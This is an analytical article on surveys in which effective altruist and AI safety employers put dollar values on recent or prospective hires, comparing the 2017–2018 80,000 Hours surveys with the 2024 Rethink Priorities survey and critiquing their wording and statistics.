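# Surveys of effective altruist and AI safety employers on the dollar value of a hire

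## What it means to put a dollar value on a hire

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The organisations that grew out of it work on problems such as global poverty, animal welfare and the risks from advanced AI, and many of them depend on donations. Someone who wants to help can do direct work, by taking a job at an organisation that tackles such a problem, or can earn to give, by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the pay. Todd prefers a wider meaning of earning to give, discussed in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), in which a person earns more than they otherwise would have and donates more because of it. Someone with a moderately paid job who gives 10% of their salary can qualify.

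Todd ran 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, and many of its readers were choosing between these two routes. To compare them, an adviser needs to know how large a donation would do as much good as a particular person in a particular job. Employers seemed the obvious people to ask. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reported a first attempt to ask them. It advised anyone as skilled as these organisations' latest hires to earn to give if they could donate more than the average answer over the years they would otherwise spend in the job.

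Todd later doubted that talent could be treated as a single input, the way economists' models treat labour and capital. Someone who would make a good safety researcher may make a poor trader. An exchange rate between "a worker" and "a donation" therefore means little until someone specifies the worker, the post and what would happen otherwise.

### The value-add of a hire

The clearest statement of what employers ought to be estimating comes from 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, a set of notes from 2019. It defines the value-add of an employee over three years, compared with a world in which the organisation never tried to hire:

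value-add = extra impact − salary − management time − other costs of hiring

Management time, including the hours managers spend on hiring, is counted at its opportunity cost, which is the value of what the managers would otherwise have done. Other costs include changes to an organisation's culture.

To subtract a salary from the value of an employee's work, someone has to express that value in dollars. This is awkward for a charity, whose product may be a research report or a change in policy. The natural way is to ask how large a donation would do as much good. The unit of measurement is then the marginal dollar, which is the next dollar the organisation would receive, valued by the good it would do. The value of that dollar varies between organisations, so one that already has all the money it can use will put a high dollar value on even an average employee.

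80,000 Hours tried the formula on GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. GiveWell then had about 25 employees and moved around $100 million a year. A hire who made its recommendations 3% better would add $3 million a year, or $9 million over three years. Subtracting a salary of $100,000 a year and a very generous $1 million a year for management time leaves $5.7 million. 80,000 Hours meant the example only to show that a price in the millions is not obviously absurd. If the improvement were 1%, the hire would lose the organisation $300,000 over the same period, and a manager probably could not reliably tell a 1% improvement from a 3% one.

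The valuation described so far compares making the hire with hiring no one. If the organisation would otherwise have hired candidate B, 80,000 Hours values candidate A at A's value-add minus B's.

### Replaceability

Early effective altruists used this subtraction to argue for earning to give. They reasoned that if you turn down a charity job, someone else will do similar work, whereas if you turn down a bank job, whoever takes it will probably keep the money rather than donate it. Todd still counts this difference in replaceability as a point in favour of earning to give, other things being equal, but he rejects the strong version of the argument, on which the charity worker achieves nothing.

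He measures replaceability as a fraction: the difference a person really makes by being in the job, divided by what the person visibly does there. Take a doctor who appears to save a hundred lives. If ninety of those patients would have survived without this doctor, the fraction is 10%. (The scale runs backwards from what its name, the replaceability factor, suggests: someone nobody could replace scores 100%.)

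According to Todd, four things affect the fraction. First, returns diminish, so the 100,001st doctor in Britain treats less urgent cases than the average one. Second, by supply and demand, one more willing worker pushes pay down slightly and lets employers hire slightly more people. Todd guesses that this halves a person's effect on average, but the range is wide. A newcomer to a profession that caps its numbers may add nobody, while a fast-growing organisation that takes anyone above a certain bar gains a whole extra worker. Third, some people do far more than their pay reflects, as the best surgeons on a standard salary may. Fourth, whoever would otherwise have had the job does something else.

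That last effect can be large in a small field where most applicants share the same aims. If A takes the job, the world gets A's value-add plus whatever B does elsewhere. If A earns to give, the world gets B's value-add plus A's donations. So A should take the job when

A's value-add − B's value-add + B's work elsewhere > A's donations

An employer asked to put a dollar value on hiring A rather than B has no particular reason to think about B's next job, and an answer that leaves it out will understate the case for direct work. Koehler objected that if a field has more able people than good jobs, B may find nothing useful to do. Todd replied that B can always earn to give, which sets a minimum on the value of B's next job, though perhaps a low one.

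Todd thought it would not be crazy for A, the top candidate, to have twice the impact of B, the marginal one, in which case replaceability takes away at most half of A's apparent effect. The 2019 notes give a statistical reason to expect gaps at the top. Among a hundred people whose heights follow a normal distribution, the tallest and second tallest differ by about as much as the 36th and the 50th. If ability has a fatter tail than height, the gap at the top is wider still. This argument concerns real ability, but an employer sees only interviews and work tests.

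### Three candidates and a manager's time

Small differences in output can become large differences in value added. In 80,000 Hours' example, each hire takes up a tenth of a manager's time, which the organisation values at $100,000 a year.

| Candidate | Output per year | Management time | Value-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

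A produces 36% more than B and adds five times as much value. C, who produces two thirds of what A does, adds nothing.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't change how much more A is worth than B. A beats B by $40,000 a year both before and after subtracting the same cost from each, so an employer choosing between them should give up at most $40,000 a year for A. Counting the manager's time does reduce the value of hiring B to only $10,000 a year, and an employer might reasonably leave the post empty instead. Counting that time also raises A's replaceability factor from about 27% (40/150) when judged by output to 80% (40/50) when judged by value-add.

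The example also leaves out pay. Unless those outputs are already net of salary, a $50,000 salary reduces A's value-add to zero and puts B's and C's well below zero.

The gap in dollars widens when candidates differ in what they cost to manage, and 80,000 Hours thought they differ dramatically. A trusted and independent hire may need almost no supervision, while a bad fit can take up a manager's week and demoralise everyone else. Suppose A needs only half the management that B does. A's value-add rises to $100,000 and the gap grows to $90,000, more than half of which now comes from the difference in management time.

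### Four prices for one person

Surveys have asked employers for four different quantities that are easy to confuse. A hypothetical hire shows how much they can differ. A research charity has a first choice and a runner-up for a three-year post. After subtracting the cost of pay and management time, the first choice would add $150,000 a year and the runner-up $120,000. The charity measures all value and costs in equivalent donations to itself.

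The *runner-up premium* is the amount of money that would make an employer indifferent between its first and second choice for a job. Here it is three times $30,000, or $90,000.

The *vacancy price* is the sum that would make the employer indifferent to leaving the post unfilled. It comes to $450,000 for the same candidate in the same round, with only the alternative to hiring them changed.

The *retention price* is the sum an employer says would make up for losing a recent hire for three years. After a year, the charity's first choice has learned the job and needs less supervision, so we can put their value-add at $240,000 a year. If the charity could not refill the post, it would lose $720,000. If it could, it might spend $60,000 of senior staff time on a new round, have nobody for six months, and then hire someone as good as the old runner-up. That person would add $300,000 over the remaining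 two and a half years, and the retention price would fall to $480,000. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) included the retention question, and its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) included a reworded version. Neither wording mentioned a replacement, so respondents had to decide for themselves which case to imagine. Both stipulated that nobody else would have the person's labour either, so an employer who cared about the whole field could not count good work the person might do elsewhere.

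The *recruit price* is the sum judged as valuable as one more person joining the field or community for the rest of a career. If the researcher keeps adding $240,000 a year for thirty years, the total is $7.2 million. The value depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value by arriving later. At 10% a year, the same career is worth about $2.3 million. The money also goes to someone else. In 2024, David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked how much the community as a whole would need to receive, for instance through an addition to a major funder's available money. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked what one large funder, Open Philanthropy, should be willing to pay to add a person able to get a particular kind of job.

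So the same researcher can have prices from $90,000 to $7.2 million, an eightyfold range, even when everyone agrees on how good the researcher is. Which price matters depends on who is deciding. Someone weighing a job offer against a donation to the same charity needs the runner-up premium plus the value of whatever the runner-up would do instead. The retention price is more useful to an employee thinking of quitting to earn to give, and the recruit price is more useful to a funder deciding how much to spend on drawing new people into the field.

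The dollar value of a hire also has to specify the period it covers. In its 2016 survey, 80,000 Hours asked employers what donation would make them indifferent between hiring and not hiring the last person they took on, which is close to asking the price of leaving the job vacant. It forgot to specify whether the donation would arrive once or every year. It later replaced each figure with a range whose lower end was a quarter of the original, reasoning that people in their late twenties stay in a job for about four years.

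80,000 Hours was looking by 2019 for a question that would serve job seekers better. In its rough draft, which it had not yet piloted, a genie offers an employer either an applicant created from thin air or a sum of money. The applicant would be better than the next best candidate by the same percentage as the employer's last hire had seemed to be at the time of the decision, and would then live an ordinary life, perhaps doing useful work elsewhere later on. The money would go to whichever organisations the employer named. This makes money a better measure of a hire's value, since an employer with plenty of cash can send it where it would do more good. The draft also relies on how the last hire looked before anyone knew how it turned out. But a person created from nothing displaces nobody and brings the value of a whole career, so the answer would be closer to the value of gaining an extra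 recruit than to the value of hiring the best candidate over the runner-up. 80,000 Hours also worried that each such fix made the question less intuitive, and the answers perhaps less reliable.

### The surveys

Most of the people asked to put a dollar value on a hire were leaders and senior staff of effective altruist organisations. Some of these organisations work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. For the 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities worked with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community. Rethink Priorities surveyed people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering for people who run this kind of community-building work, and sent a shorter version to other organisations.

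More recent surveys aimed specifically at AI safety employers have concentrated on skills. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, described the kinds of candidates employers struggle to find but gave no dollar values. MATS Research, which prepares people for jobs in AI safety, interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about skills gaps and obstacles to hiring.

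| Year | Organiser | Respondents | Quantity asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80,000 Hours | 16 organisations, 12 of which answered the price question | Close to a vacancy price |
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | 38 people | Retention price |
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours | 37 people, 18 of whom answered the recruit question | Retention price, recruit price |
| 2024 | Rethink Priorities, with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours | 25 people at the forum, plus 7 responses from other organisations | Runner-up premium, vacancy price, recruit price |
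| 2025 | 80,000 Hours (Barnes) | 38 people | Hiring needs; no price published |
| 2025 | MATS Research | 23 interviews | Skills and hiring constraints; not a quantitative study |

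## The 2017 and 2018 surveys: the price of losing a recent hire for three years

80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* in 2015, a year before it first asked employers to put a dollar value on a hire. The twelve answers it received in August 2016 had a median of $307,000 and a mean of $505,000, which was pulled up by a few very high answers. Because of the confusion between one-off and yearly donations, these figures became ranges of $77,000 to $307,000 for the median and $126,000 to $505,000 for the mean, which 80,000 Hours treated as yearly values.

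These ranges were loose, but 80,000 Hours used them in its career advice. *Working at effective altruist organisations* described them as substantially more than most people could donate, even in the best-paid industries. It recommended direct work over earning to give for anyone who thought the organisations effective and fitted such a job as well as recent hires did. It acknowledged that employers had a reason to overstate their answers, to attract recruits, and a reason to understate them, so that staff would not demand a pay rise. It said earning to give could still compete for someone able to donate more than $100,000 a year, partly because of these incentives and partly because donors can change where they give. It also suggested that job seekers ask the employer directly what donation it would accept in their place.

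80,000 Hours promised to reword the question for the next survey.

### Who answered

80,000 Hours collected most of the 2017 answers in August at the EA Leaders Forum in Oakland, and emailed groups that had not attended. It wanted at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and whose founders identified strongly with effective altruism. Of the 44 people it approached, 38 (86%) filled in the survey. Five came from Open Philanthropy, and three each from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and 80,000 Hours, which was therefore among the most heavily represented organisations in its own survey. Respondents without an employer in the movement could not put a dollar value on a hire, and 24 people gave a figure for senior staff and 23 for junior staff.

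When 80,000 Hours (2017) announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the respondents objected to the sample. This person counted 14 respondents who worked on building or studying the movement, 12.5 on the far future, 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals, with the halves coming from an organisation that worked on two causes. The survey's author replied that any definition leaves borderline cases, and that groups such as the Against Malaria Foundation, whose leaders did not mainly identify with the movement, fell outside the one the survey used.

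The objector was worried about the survey's ranking of causes, but the imbalance also matters for the prices. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* later described global health as significantly shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks. An employer that is short of money will accept a smaller donation as compensation for losing a member of staff, so a sample with more poverty charities would probably have produced lower prices.

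80,000 Hours ran the 2018 survey at the same forum in June and again followed up by email. 37 people answered and 18 did not, a response rate of about two thirds. The sample overlapped heavily with the earlier one but added people from OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had not taken part in 2017.

Most respondents in both years asked for anonymity, so 80,000 Hours published the spread of answers without names. Readers can't tell which organisations gave the highest prices, or whether anyone who responded in both years changed their answer.

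80,000 Hours also calculated averages weighted by budget in 2017. If an organisation accounted for 20% of the combined budget of all those surveyed, its answers together got 20% of the weight, however many of its staff replied. 80,000 Hours dropped the weighting in 2018, saying that it had taken more time than any other part of the analysis and had made little difference. For senior hires, the difference was small only when one extreme answer was excluded. Weighting then raised the 2017 mean from $3.6 million to $4.1 million. With that answer included, it raised the mean from $7.6 million to $12.8 million.

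### The wording

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked employers how much money they would have needed that day to be indifferent about a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for a further three years. In 2018, it asked instead about a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Respondents gave one figure for a senior hire and another for a junior one.

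These are slightly different losses. Taken literally, the 2017 question describes someone arriving three years late, so the employer misses their first three years, including the months spent learning the job. The 2018 question describes losing someone the employer has already trained. That loss should be larger, so the change of wording alone could have raised the answers. 80,000 Hours seems to have treated the two as interchangeable, since its 2018 summary refers to getting the right person into a post three years earlier and, further down the page, to keeping a recent hire from leaving. Respondents may well have blurred them too.

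Neither wording mentions a replacement. But 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, a career review that relied on the 2017 prices, says the figures "already account for replaceability" because leaders had allowed for the possibility of hiring someone else. 80,000 Hours may have told them to do this elsewhere on the form. If it didn't, the published averages mix prices that assume the job stays empty with prices that assume someone else is hired. For the research charity in the earlier example, the second price was a third lower.

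The surveys asked for a *willingness to accept*, the least money a person would take to give something up, rather than the most they would pay to get it. 80,000 Hours nevertheless headed the 2017 results "willingness to pay". In 2018 it warned that the sums were extra donations an employer would forgo, and that employers would have answered differently if the money had to come out of their existing budgets. It added that it had not got respondents to consider what else the employee or the donor's money could have done, which inflated the prices relative to what a funder ought to pay.

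The "senior" and "junior" categories were both broad. Typical senior roles were director of operations, director of research, and chief executive or founder. Junior roles included research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers. A small charity might close if it lost its founder, so the price of losing a founder could easily be many times that of losing an operations director at the same organisation.

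### The answers

When 80,000 Hours set the two years side by side, it gave these figures:

| | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
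| 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million | $1.0 million | $3.21 million |

In the 2018 survey, the 90th-percentile price for losing a senior hire was more than fifty times the 10th-percentile price.

The means are far above the medians because a few people gave enormous figures. 80,000 Hours reported that a single outlier, which it had checked and found not to be an error, raised the 2017 mean for senior hires from $3.6 million to $7.6 million. There were about 24 answers, so that person must have said something close to $100 million, more than half of the total for all respondents. A figure of $8 million for a senior hire in 2017 therefore mostly reflects one person's answer. The typical answer was about $1 million.

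The junior figures for 2017 are even odder, because the mean is higher than the 90th percentile. This can happen only if one or two answers are far larger than the rest. Given the published figures, at least one person must have priced a junior hire at around $7 million or more.

80,000 Hours defended the 2017 results by saying that many answers were high, so a few people had not skewed them. About a third of the junior prices were above $500,000, which supports the claim that many employers value staff highly but doesn't justify relying on the mean. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thought, but it is also limited because these employers differed in size, funding and the jobs they had in mind. A price of $10 million might be roughly right for one of them and absurd for another.

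The 2017 means also changed between publications. The original article gave $7.6 million for senior hires and $1.2 million for junior ones, and the 2018 comparison gave $8.2 million and $1.3 million for the same survey. 80,000 Hours did not explain the difference. Leaving out two answers at or near zero from each group would produce both changes, but that explanation is a guess from the arithmetic. The medians are the same in both versions.

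### How similar the two years were

80,000 Hours described the 2018 prices as "very similar" to those of 2017. It said that answers to the questions it repeated had generally not changed much, and that this gave it more confidence in the earlier survey.

The senior means are close, as are the 90th percentiles, but the median senior price tripled and the median junior price rose by 80%. The closeness of the means is also partly a coincidence. The 2017 mean depended on one answer of about $100 million. The published 2018 figures are inconsistent with an answer that large, but nine of that year's 27 respondents named $10 million or more. Without the 2017 outlier, the mean senior price roughly doubled in a year, from $3.6 million to $7.4 million.

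Chance alone is not a very good explanation for the tripled median. As a rough check, if the answers in both years came from one population, with a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale and about the spread in the table, two independent samples of this size would have medians at least three times apart only around three or four times in a hundred. The real answers may not follow that distribution, though, and with so few answers and people favouring round numbers like $1 million, two or three respondents can move a median a long way.

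The 2018 results do not show that senior staff had become three times as valuable. The wording had changed in a way that might push prices up, some of the respondents were new, and a larger share of those invited did not reply. Respondents had also had a year to take in the 2017 results, and 80,000 Hours itself suggested that reading about them might have primed people. It noted that others had widely discussed and largely accepted similar figures since publication.

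That last point weakens the case for extra confidence, because a leader who has read that colleagues valued a senior hire at over a million dollars can start from that number. This could have caused some of any agreement between the two surveys, and their medians did not agree especially well anyway. The surveys do support the vaguer conclusion that in both years most of these leaders valued a senior hire at a million dollars or more and a junior hire at hundreds of thousands.

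Time pressure is another reason to keep the claim vague. 80,000 Hours expected that many people had answered hard questions quickly and intuitively. On one of the trickier questions in 2017, many respondents wrote 1/x when they meant x.

### From prices to career advice

To compare these prices with a donor's giving, we can divide them by three. The junior medians come to about $83,000 a year in 2017 and $150,000 in 2018, and the senior medians to about $333,000 and $1 million. (The true yearly equivalents are a little higher, because the surveys specified a lump sum paid at once and employers prefer money sooner. At the 14% discount rate of the median organisation in 2017, $333,000 becomes about $378,000.)

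Few people could give nearly that much. In its series on the 2019 EA Survey, a yearly survey of the effective altruism community, Rethink Charity reported that the median donation was $832 in 2017 and $990 in 2018, excluding people who had joined the community since. The median valuation of a junior hire in 2017 was therefore about a hundred times that year's median donation. But 1.3% of donors gave 57% of the money in 2018, and people seriously weighing earning to give against direct work would mostly have been aiming for that top group.

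Among large donors the comparison is much closer. In 2016 80,000 Hours had surveyed 22 people who were earning to give and who it thought might soon be donating over $50,000 a year. As 80,000 Hours reported, they gave $5.6 million a year between them, or about $255,000 each on average. That is three times the yearly price of a junior hire at the 2017 median, and about three quarters of the price of a senior one. (For scale, the respondent who said $100 million was valuing three years of one person's work at nearly eighteen years of giving by all 22.)

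80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* uses the example of Jeff, a software engineer at Google who earned $250,000 and donated half of it. Suppose one of the surveyed organisations offered Jeff a junior job, and he would otherwise donate to that organisation. By the 2017 median, the employer would want $83,000 a year for losing him, which is less than the $125,000 he would give, so he should keep donating instead. By the 2018 median, or the mean from either year, he should take the job. The advice for a well-paid and generous person considering a junior role therefore depended on which survey and which average they used. For senior roles it depended on them much less, since someone has to be rich to give $333,000 a year, let alone $1 million.

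80,000 Hours drew a firmer conclusion. It wrote in 2017 that, if the figures were correct, many of these employees were having much more impact than they could by earning to give. It saw "huge value" in readers finding out whether they might suit such a job, and told those who would that it was likely their highest-impact option.

This advice came with conditions. The price would apply best to someone who suited the role far better than whoever else the employer would have hired, had an offer from one of the organisations most short of staff (usually a larger one), and would be in a fairly senior role. It would also apply better to someone who needed little training, because the figures were for recent hires, who had already been through selection. 80,000 Hours said that the figures therefore overestimated the value of an additional hire. In 2018 it added the condition that the reader not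 be able to earn very large amounts, and said that most people would not be suited to these positions.

A more basic assumption was that readers thought these organisations were among the best places to donate. 80,000 Hours argued that, in that case, a price in donations to the employer was also a price in donations to top charities. This reasoning fails for an excellent organisation with little use for more money, since a donor who gave elsewhere could do more good with much less than the price its leaders named. The 2018 page partly addressed this by describing the figures as donations above what the organisations already received, and by acknowledging that giving to another organisation with a greater need for money could be better still.

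The 2017 survey had not separated operations staff from other staff, so for its operations review 80,000 Hours put the question to two managers who had hired for operations roles. Kyle Scott, who managed operations staff at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, gave figures of $300,000 for a good junior hire and $5 million for a senior one. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute put the value of an excellent operations hire towards the high end of the survey results, including the multimillion-dollar figures for senior staff.

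Snyder-Beattie also said that a typical project manager at the institute brought in about $1 million a year in grants from research councils and trusts, so even counting only the money they raised, a project manager might contribute more than someone earning to give. This is better evidence than an intuition because it ties an employee's value to money the institute received. But it doesn't show how much of that money another project manager would have raised, or how much of the credit belongs to the researchers whose work won the grants.

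### The warnings

By October 2018 readers were asking why organisations that valued their staff so highly hired so few people and turned away applicants who looked qualified. On 12 October, 80,000 Hours edited its 2018 page and published a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. The reply stressed that employers had valued their staff after seeing how they turned out. Applicants instead need to know how much value an employer should expect from a new person before it spends senior staff time finding and training them, with a good chance that the hire won't work out.

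In the comments, the person who wrote the survey question explained why it was about past hires. Managers trying to recall how promising someone had looked months earlier might just report how they felt about the person now, so their answers would only look like forecasts. Managers would also have struggled to put a dollar value on a future hire they hadn't yet found. Even so, the writer now thought the framing was "probably a mistake", because valuing a hire in hindsight differed from valuing one in advance more than most readers understood.

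It is hard to say how much more. Benjamin Todd suggested that hiring someone might take a month of senior staff time, worth perhaps five months of a junior employee's. That is about 14% of the 36 months the survey covered, and would take about $63,000 off the 2018 junior median of $450,000, much less than the $600,000 gap between that median and the mean. One commenter, who had recruited for an organisation outside the movement, thought the correction was far larger, because training people and learning to trust them cost much more than evaluating them. On this view, the correction could eliminate the advantage of direct work for anyone with good earning prospects. The question's author estimated that an employer has paid about half of the costs by the time it makes an offer.

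80,000 Hours made several changes to the 2018 page. Where the prices first appear, it now notes that the roles are hard to fill. In the section on prices, it explains the difference between keeping a past hire and looking for the next one, and says that it has little confidence in the answers and "would not recommend updating very much based on them". Further down, it still infers from the same results that there is huge value in finding out whether you fit one of these jobs, which fits awkwardly with that caveat.

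In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to its 2015 article and both survey pages, saying that its use of the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion. It referred readers to its list of misconceptions about the term, where it had explained that fields usually lack people with specific skills rather than talented people in general, and that an employer can place a high value on its recent hires without having reason to make hiring its top priority.

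80,000 Hours made its most thorough retreat in May 2019, when it linked the 2018 results to the notes that are the source of the value-add formula. In those notes it judged that mistakes were probably inflating the estimates. Respondents might really have taken the money if faced with the choice, or they might have been wrong to refuse it. It also listed reasons why the answers might be too low. For example, a high price feels uncomfortable to give and may put off donors. It advised job seekers, funders and employers not to rely on the precise numbers.

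80,000 Hours thought the prices were most relevant to people already working at these organisations, who probably shouldn't quit to earn to give to the same employer. For someone choosing between joining an organisation and donating to it, 80,000 Hours now saw a high price as a reason to consider donating to a project that was shorter of money. It still took the surveys as evidence that leaders valued recent hires very highly, plausibly more than a six-figure donation to the same organisation every year.

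80,000 Hours did not add these doubts to every page that had used the numbers. The 2017 article included a caution from the start that such estimates are very hard to make, and it now has the April notice about vocabulary and a link to the 2018 survey. But it does not include 80,000 Hours' later advice against relying on the prices, and it still describes such a job as likely the best option for well-suited readers. 80,000 Hours has since revised the operations review to mention the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022, but the review still includes the 2017 averages and the statement that they account for replaceability.

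## The 2024 survey: the first choice against the second

### Repairing the question

In 2019, 80,000 Hours tried to fix several faults in its 2018 question with one draft question, in which a genie offers an employer either an applicant or money to send anywhere. The draft addressed hindsight, employers who had little use for another donation, and the stipulation that the lost employee would work for nobody else. The 2018 question had also compared losing a person with gaining money. Because people may value losses and gains differently, 80,000 Hours wanted employers to compare two gains or two losses.

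The drawback was that hardly anyone could answer the question well in a few minutes. An employer would have to remember how the last hire had compared with the runner-up, turn that into a percentage, apply it to an imaginary applicant for the next post, and forecast the rest of that applicant's career. The employer would then have to think of the best use in the world for an unknown amount of money.

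Two of the aims also conflicted. 80,000 Hours thought people answer better about particular people they have worked with than about hypothetical ones, which is presumably why the draft refers back to the last hire. But the 2018 question was framed in hindsight partly because managers struggle to recall how someone looked before they started, and the genie question depended on that memory. The percentage was ambiguous too. In 80,000 Hours' own example of three candidates, a 36% lead in output became a fivefold lead in value-add, so an employer's answer would have depended on which of the two they had in mind.

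Even a perfect answer would have included the rest of the applicant's career, so it would have been little help in deciding whether to accept a particular job. 80,000 Hours wanted to help people choose between a job and earning to give, between employers, between organisations to fund, and between these jobs and direct work elsewhere. It conceded that it would probably have to focus on people facing one of these choices.

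### Six years without published prices

80,000 Hours does not seem to have asked employers the genie question. In the discussion of its 2018 prices, it had said it would focus on in-depth interviews the following year. It then worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism on a survey for the 2019 Leaders Forum. The survey went to 56 people, and 33 replied.

The published results of the 2019 survey contain no dollar values for hires, although 80,000 Hours directs readers of its *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) to them. Respondents picked the kinds of talent they expected to need, divided the movement's resources between causes, and named bottlenecks and problems in the community. They also rated their funding and talent constraints on separate scales from 1 to 5. A 5 for funding meant that an organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money. A 5 for talent meant that it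 couldn't get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing the good people it had. An employer could score 4 on both, so the scales don't show how much money a hire was worth. Scores had changed very little since 2018. When respondents added constraints of their own, they most often mentioned a shortage of management time and of capacity to bring in new staff.

In 2020 a Virtual Coordination Forum replaced the Leaders Forum. The organisers do not seem to have published any dollar values from that event or from the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, though they may have collected some privately. Rethink Priorities used the 2023 survey only to compare answers about AI. The earlier values it cites, over $1 million for a junior hire and over $7 million for a senior hire, match the 2018 means.

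### Three shorter questions

*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025), published on 29 January 2025, ended the gap. It reports answers from 25 people at the 2024 forum. The organisers chose attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions, and invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising. The "typical hire" in these answers is therefore probably someone at a community-building organisation, and the prices may be a poor guide to the value of, say, a machine-learning researcher at an AI safety group.

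80,000 Hours had tried to fit everything into one question, but Rethink Priorities asked three shorter ones, about the runner-up premium, the vacancy price and the recruit price. Respondents based the first two on a typical hiring round at their own organisation, and the third on a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire. They answered each question once for junior staff and once for senior staff, giving six figures.

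The new wording dealt with some of the faults that had worried 80,000 Hours. It asked about a hiring round, which takes place before anyone knows how the hire will turn out, so the timing was closer to a job seeker's position. It also mentioned the runner-up explicitly, which was the main improvement on 2017 and 2018. But respondents may still have pictured an actual colleague they had come to value and compared that person with a vague memory of someone they rejected.

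The survey still had other faults. In the first two questions the money goes to the employer, so an organisation with plenty of cash will still name a high price. Those questions also measure willingness to accept, because they ask for compensation for a worse outcome. Only the question about the community compares one gain with another. Respondents also didn't have to consider what the runner-up would do after being turned down, which matters a good deal to a job seeker with a strong rival.

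Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism also emailed a shorter survey to about a hundred other organisations. They got seven replies, and thought many of the emails had gone to junk folders. Five respondents answered the questions about the value of a hire. Rethink Priorities had thought these organisations might name lower prices than those at the forum, if the forum attracted unusually well-funded ones, but it saw no evidence of this. Five answers were unlikely to reveal such a difference, given how widely prices varied at the forum.

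### The answers

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up premium, median | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| Runner-up premium, mean | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Vacancy price, mean | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Recruit price, mean | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The medians come from a reply to Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a job seeker's post that questioned whether long hiring rounds are worthwhile. Ball dismissed the survey, partly because it had only seven respondents. Those seven answered the emailed survey, but the prices in the table come from the forum.

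Still, fewer than 25 people gave these prices. If everyone answered in whole thousands of dollars, 19 is the only group size up to 25 that can produce a mean of $88,737, and 18 is the only one that can produce $455,278. Rethink Priorities averaged colleagues' answers to its funding question so that each organisation counted once. It did not mention doing so for the value of a hire, so an employer that sent several people may have had extra weight.

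For each question, the highest answer was typically between a hundred and a thousand times the lowest. Rethink Priorities pointed out that this spread need not reflect disagreement, since employers' circumstances differ. It focused on the means because they are more relevant to the total value of many hires and to the expected value of efforts to find new hires, but acknowledged that a mean can be far above the value of a typical hire.

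For an individual with one job offer, the median is a better starting point than the mean, and the employer's own answer is better still. Vasco Grilo, a commenter who also criticised the ratios between the answers, suggested asking the recruiter. The choice of average matters less than it did in 2017, when the means were roughly five times the median for junior staff and eight times for senior staff. The 2024 means for the runner-up premium are about twice the medians.

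Grilo quoted the junior premium as $50,737 on the day the results came out. Rethink Priorities' post now gives $88,737 in both places. It has no correction notice, but it looks as if someone fixed an error. The other results support the higher number. Rethink Priorities put the average value of a junior second choice, compared with an unfilled position, at $189,667. Subtracting that from the average vacancy price leaves $82,555, which is much closer to $88,737 than to $50,737. One respondent who named a premium of $200,000 and skipped the vacancy question would account for the remaining difference. The $50,737 may be the $50,000 median mistakenly combined with the last three digits of the mean.

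### What the second choice is worth

The corresponding average for a senior second choice was $994,722. On average, employers thought the runner-up would add about two thirds as much value as their first choice, for both junior and senior posts. The typical respondent seems to have seen a smaller gap between the two candidates. The median ratio of the vacancy price to the runner-up premium was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, which means the runner-up would add 80% as much value as the first choice in a junior post and 75% as much in a senior one.

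One commenter on Ball's post found even a one-third gap hard to believe. Taken literally, it would mean that, for the same pay, an employer would be equally happy with the first choice working about two thirds of full-time hours or the runner-up working full time. The commenter doubted that the top two people in a large pool usually differ so much, or that a hiring round could reliably tell which was better. If an employer reran the round with different work tests, someone else might win. This unreliability should reduce the premium. If half of the variation in candidates' scores is noise, the expected gap in ability between the top two is half the gap in their scores.

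The comparison with part-time work is too harsh on the runner-up because it treats the prices as output. An employer that leaves a post empty saves a salary and a manager's time, and a careful respondent would have subtracted those savings before naming a vacancy price. If the savings come to $150,000 for a junior post, the average answers imply that the first choice would produce about $422,000 and the runner-up about $333,000, or 79% as much. With larger savings, the same answers would imply a higher percentage.

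Rethink Priorities ran into the same ambiguity, because the question didn't specify whether respondents should subtract the cost of employing the person. It reported that the median value of a junior second choice was $95,000, and thought this might be close to what a hire costs once taxes, administration and management time are added to the salary. It suggested that hiring the second choice might therefore often not be worthwhile. That follows only if respondents hadn't subtracted those costs. If they had, the $95,000 is what remains after the employer has paid them, and the employer should be happy to hire the second choice.

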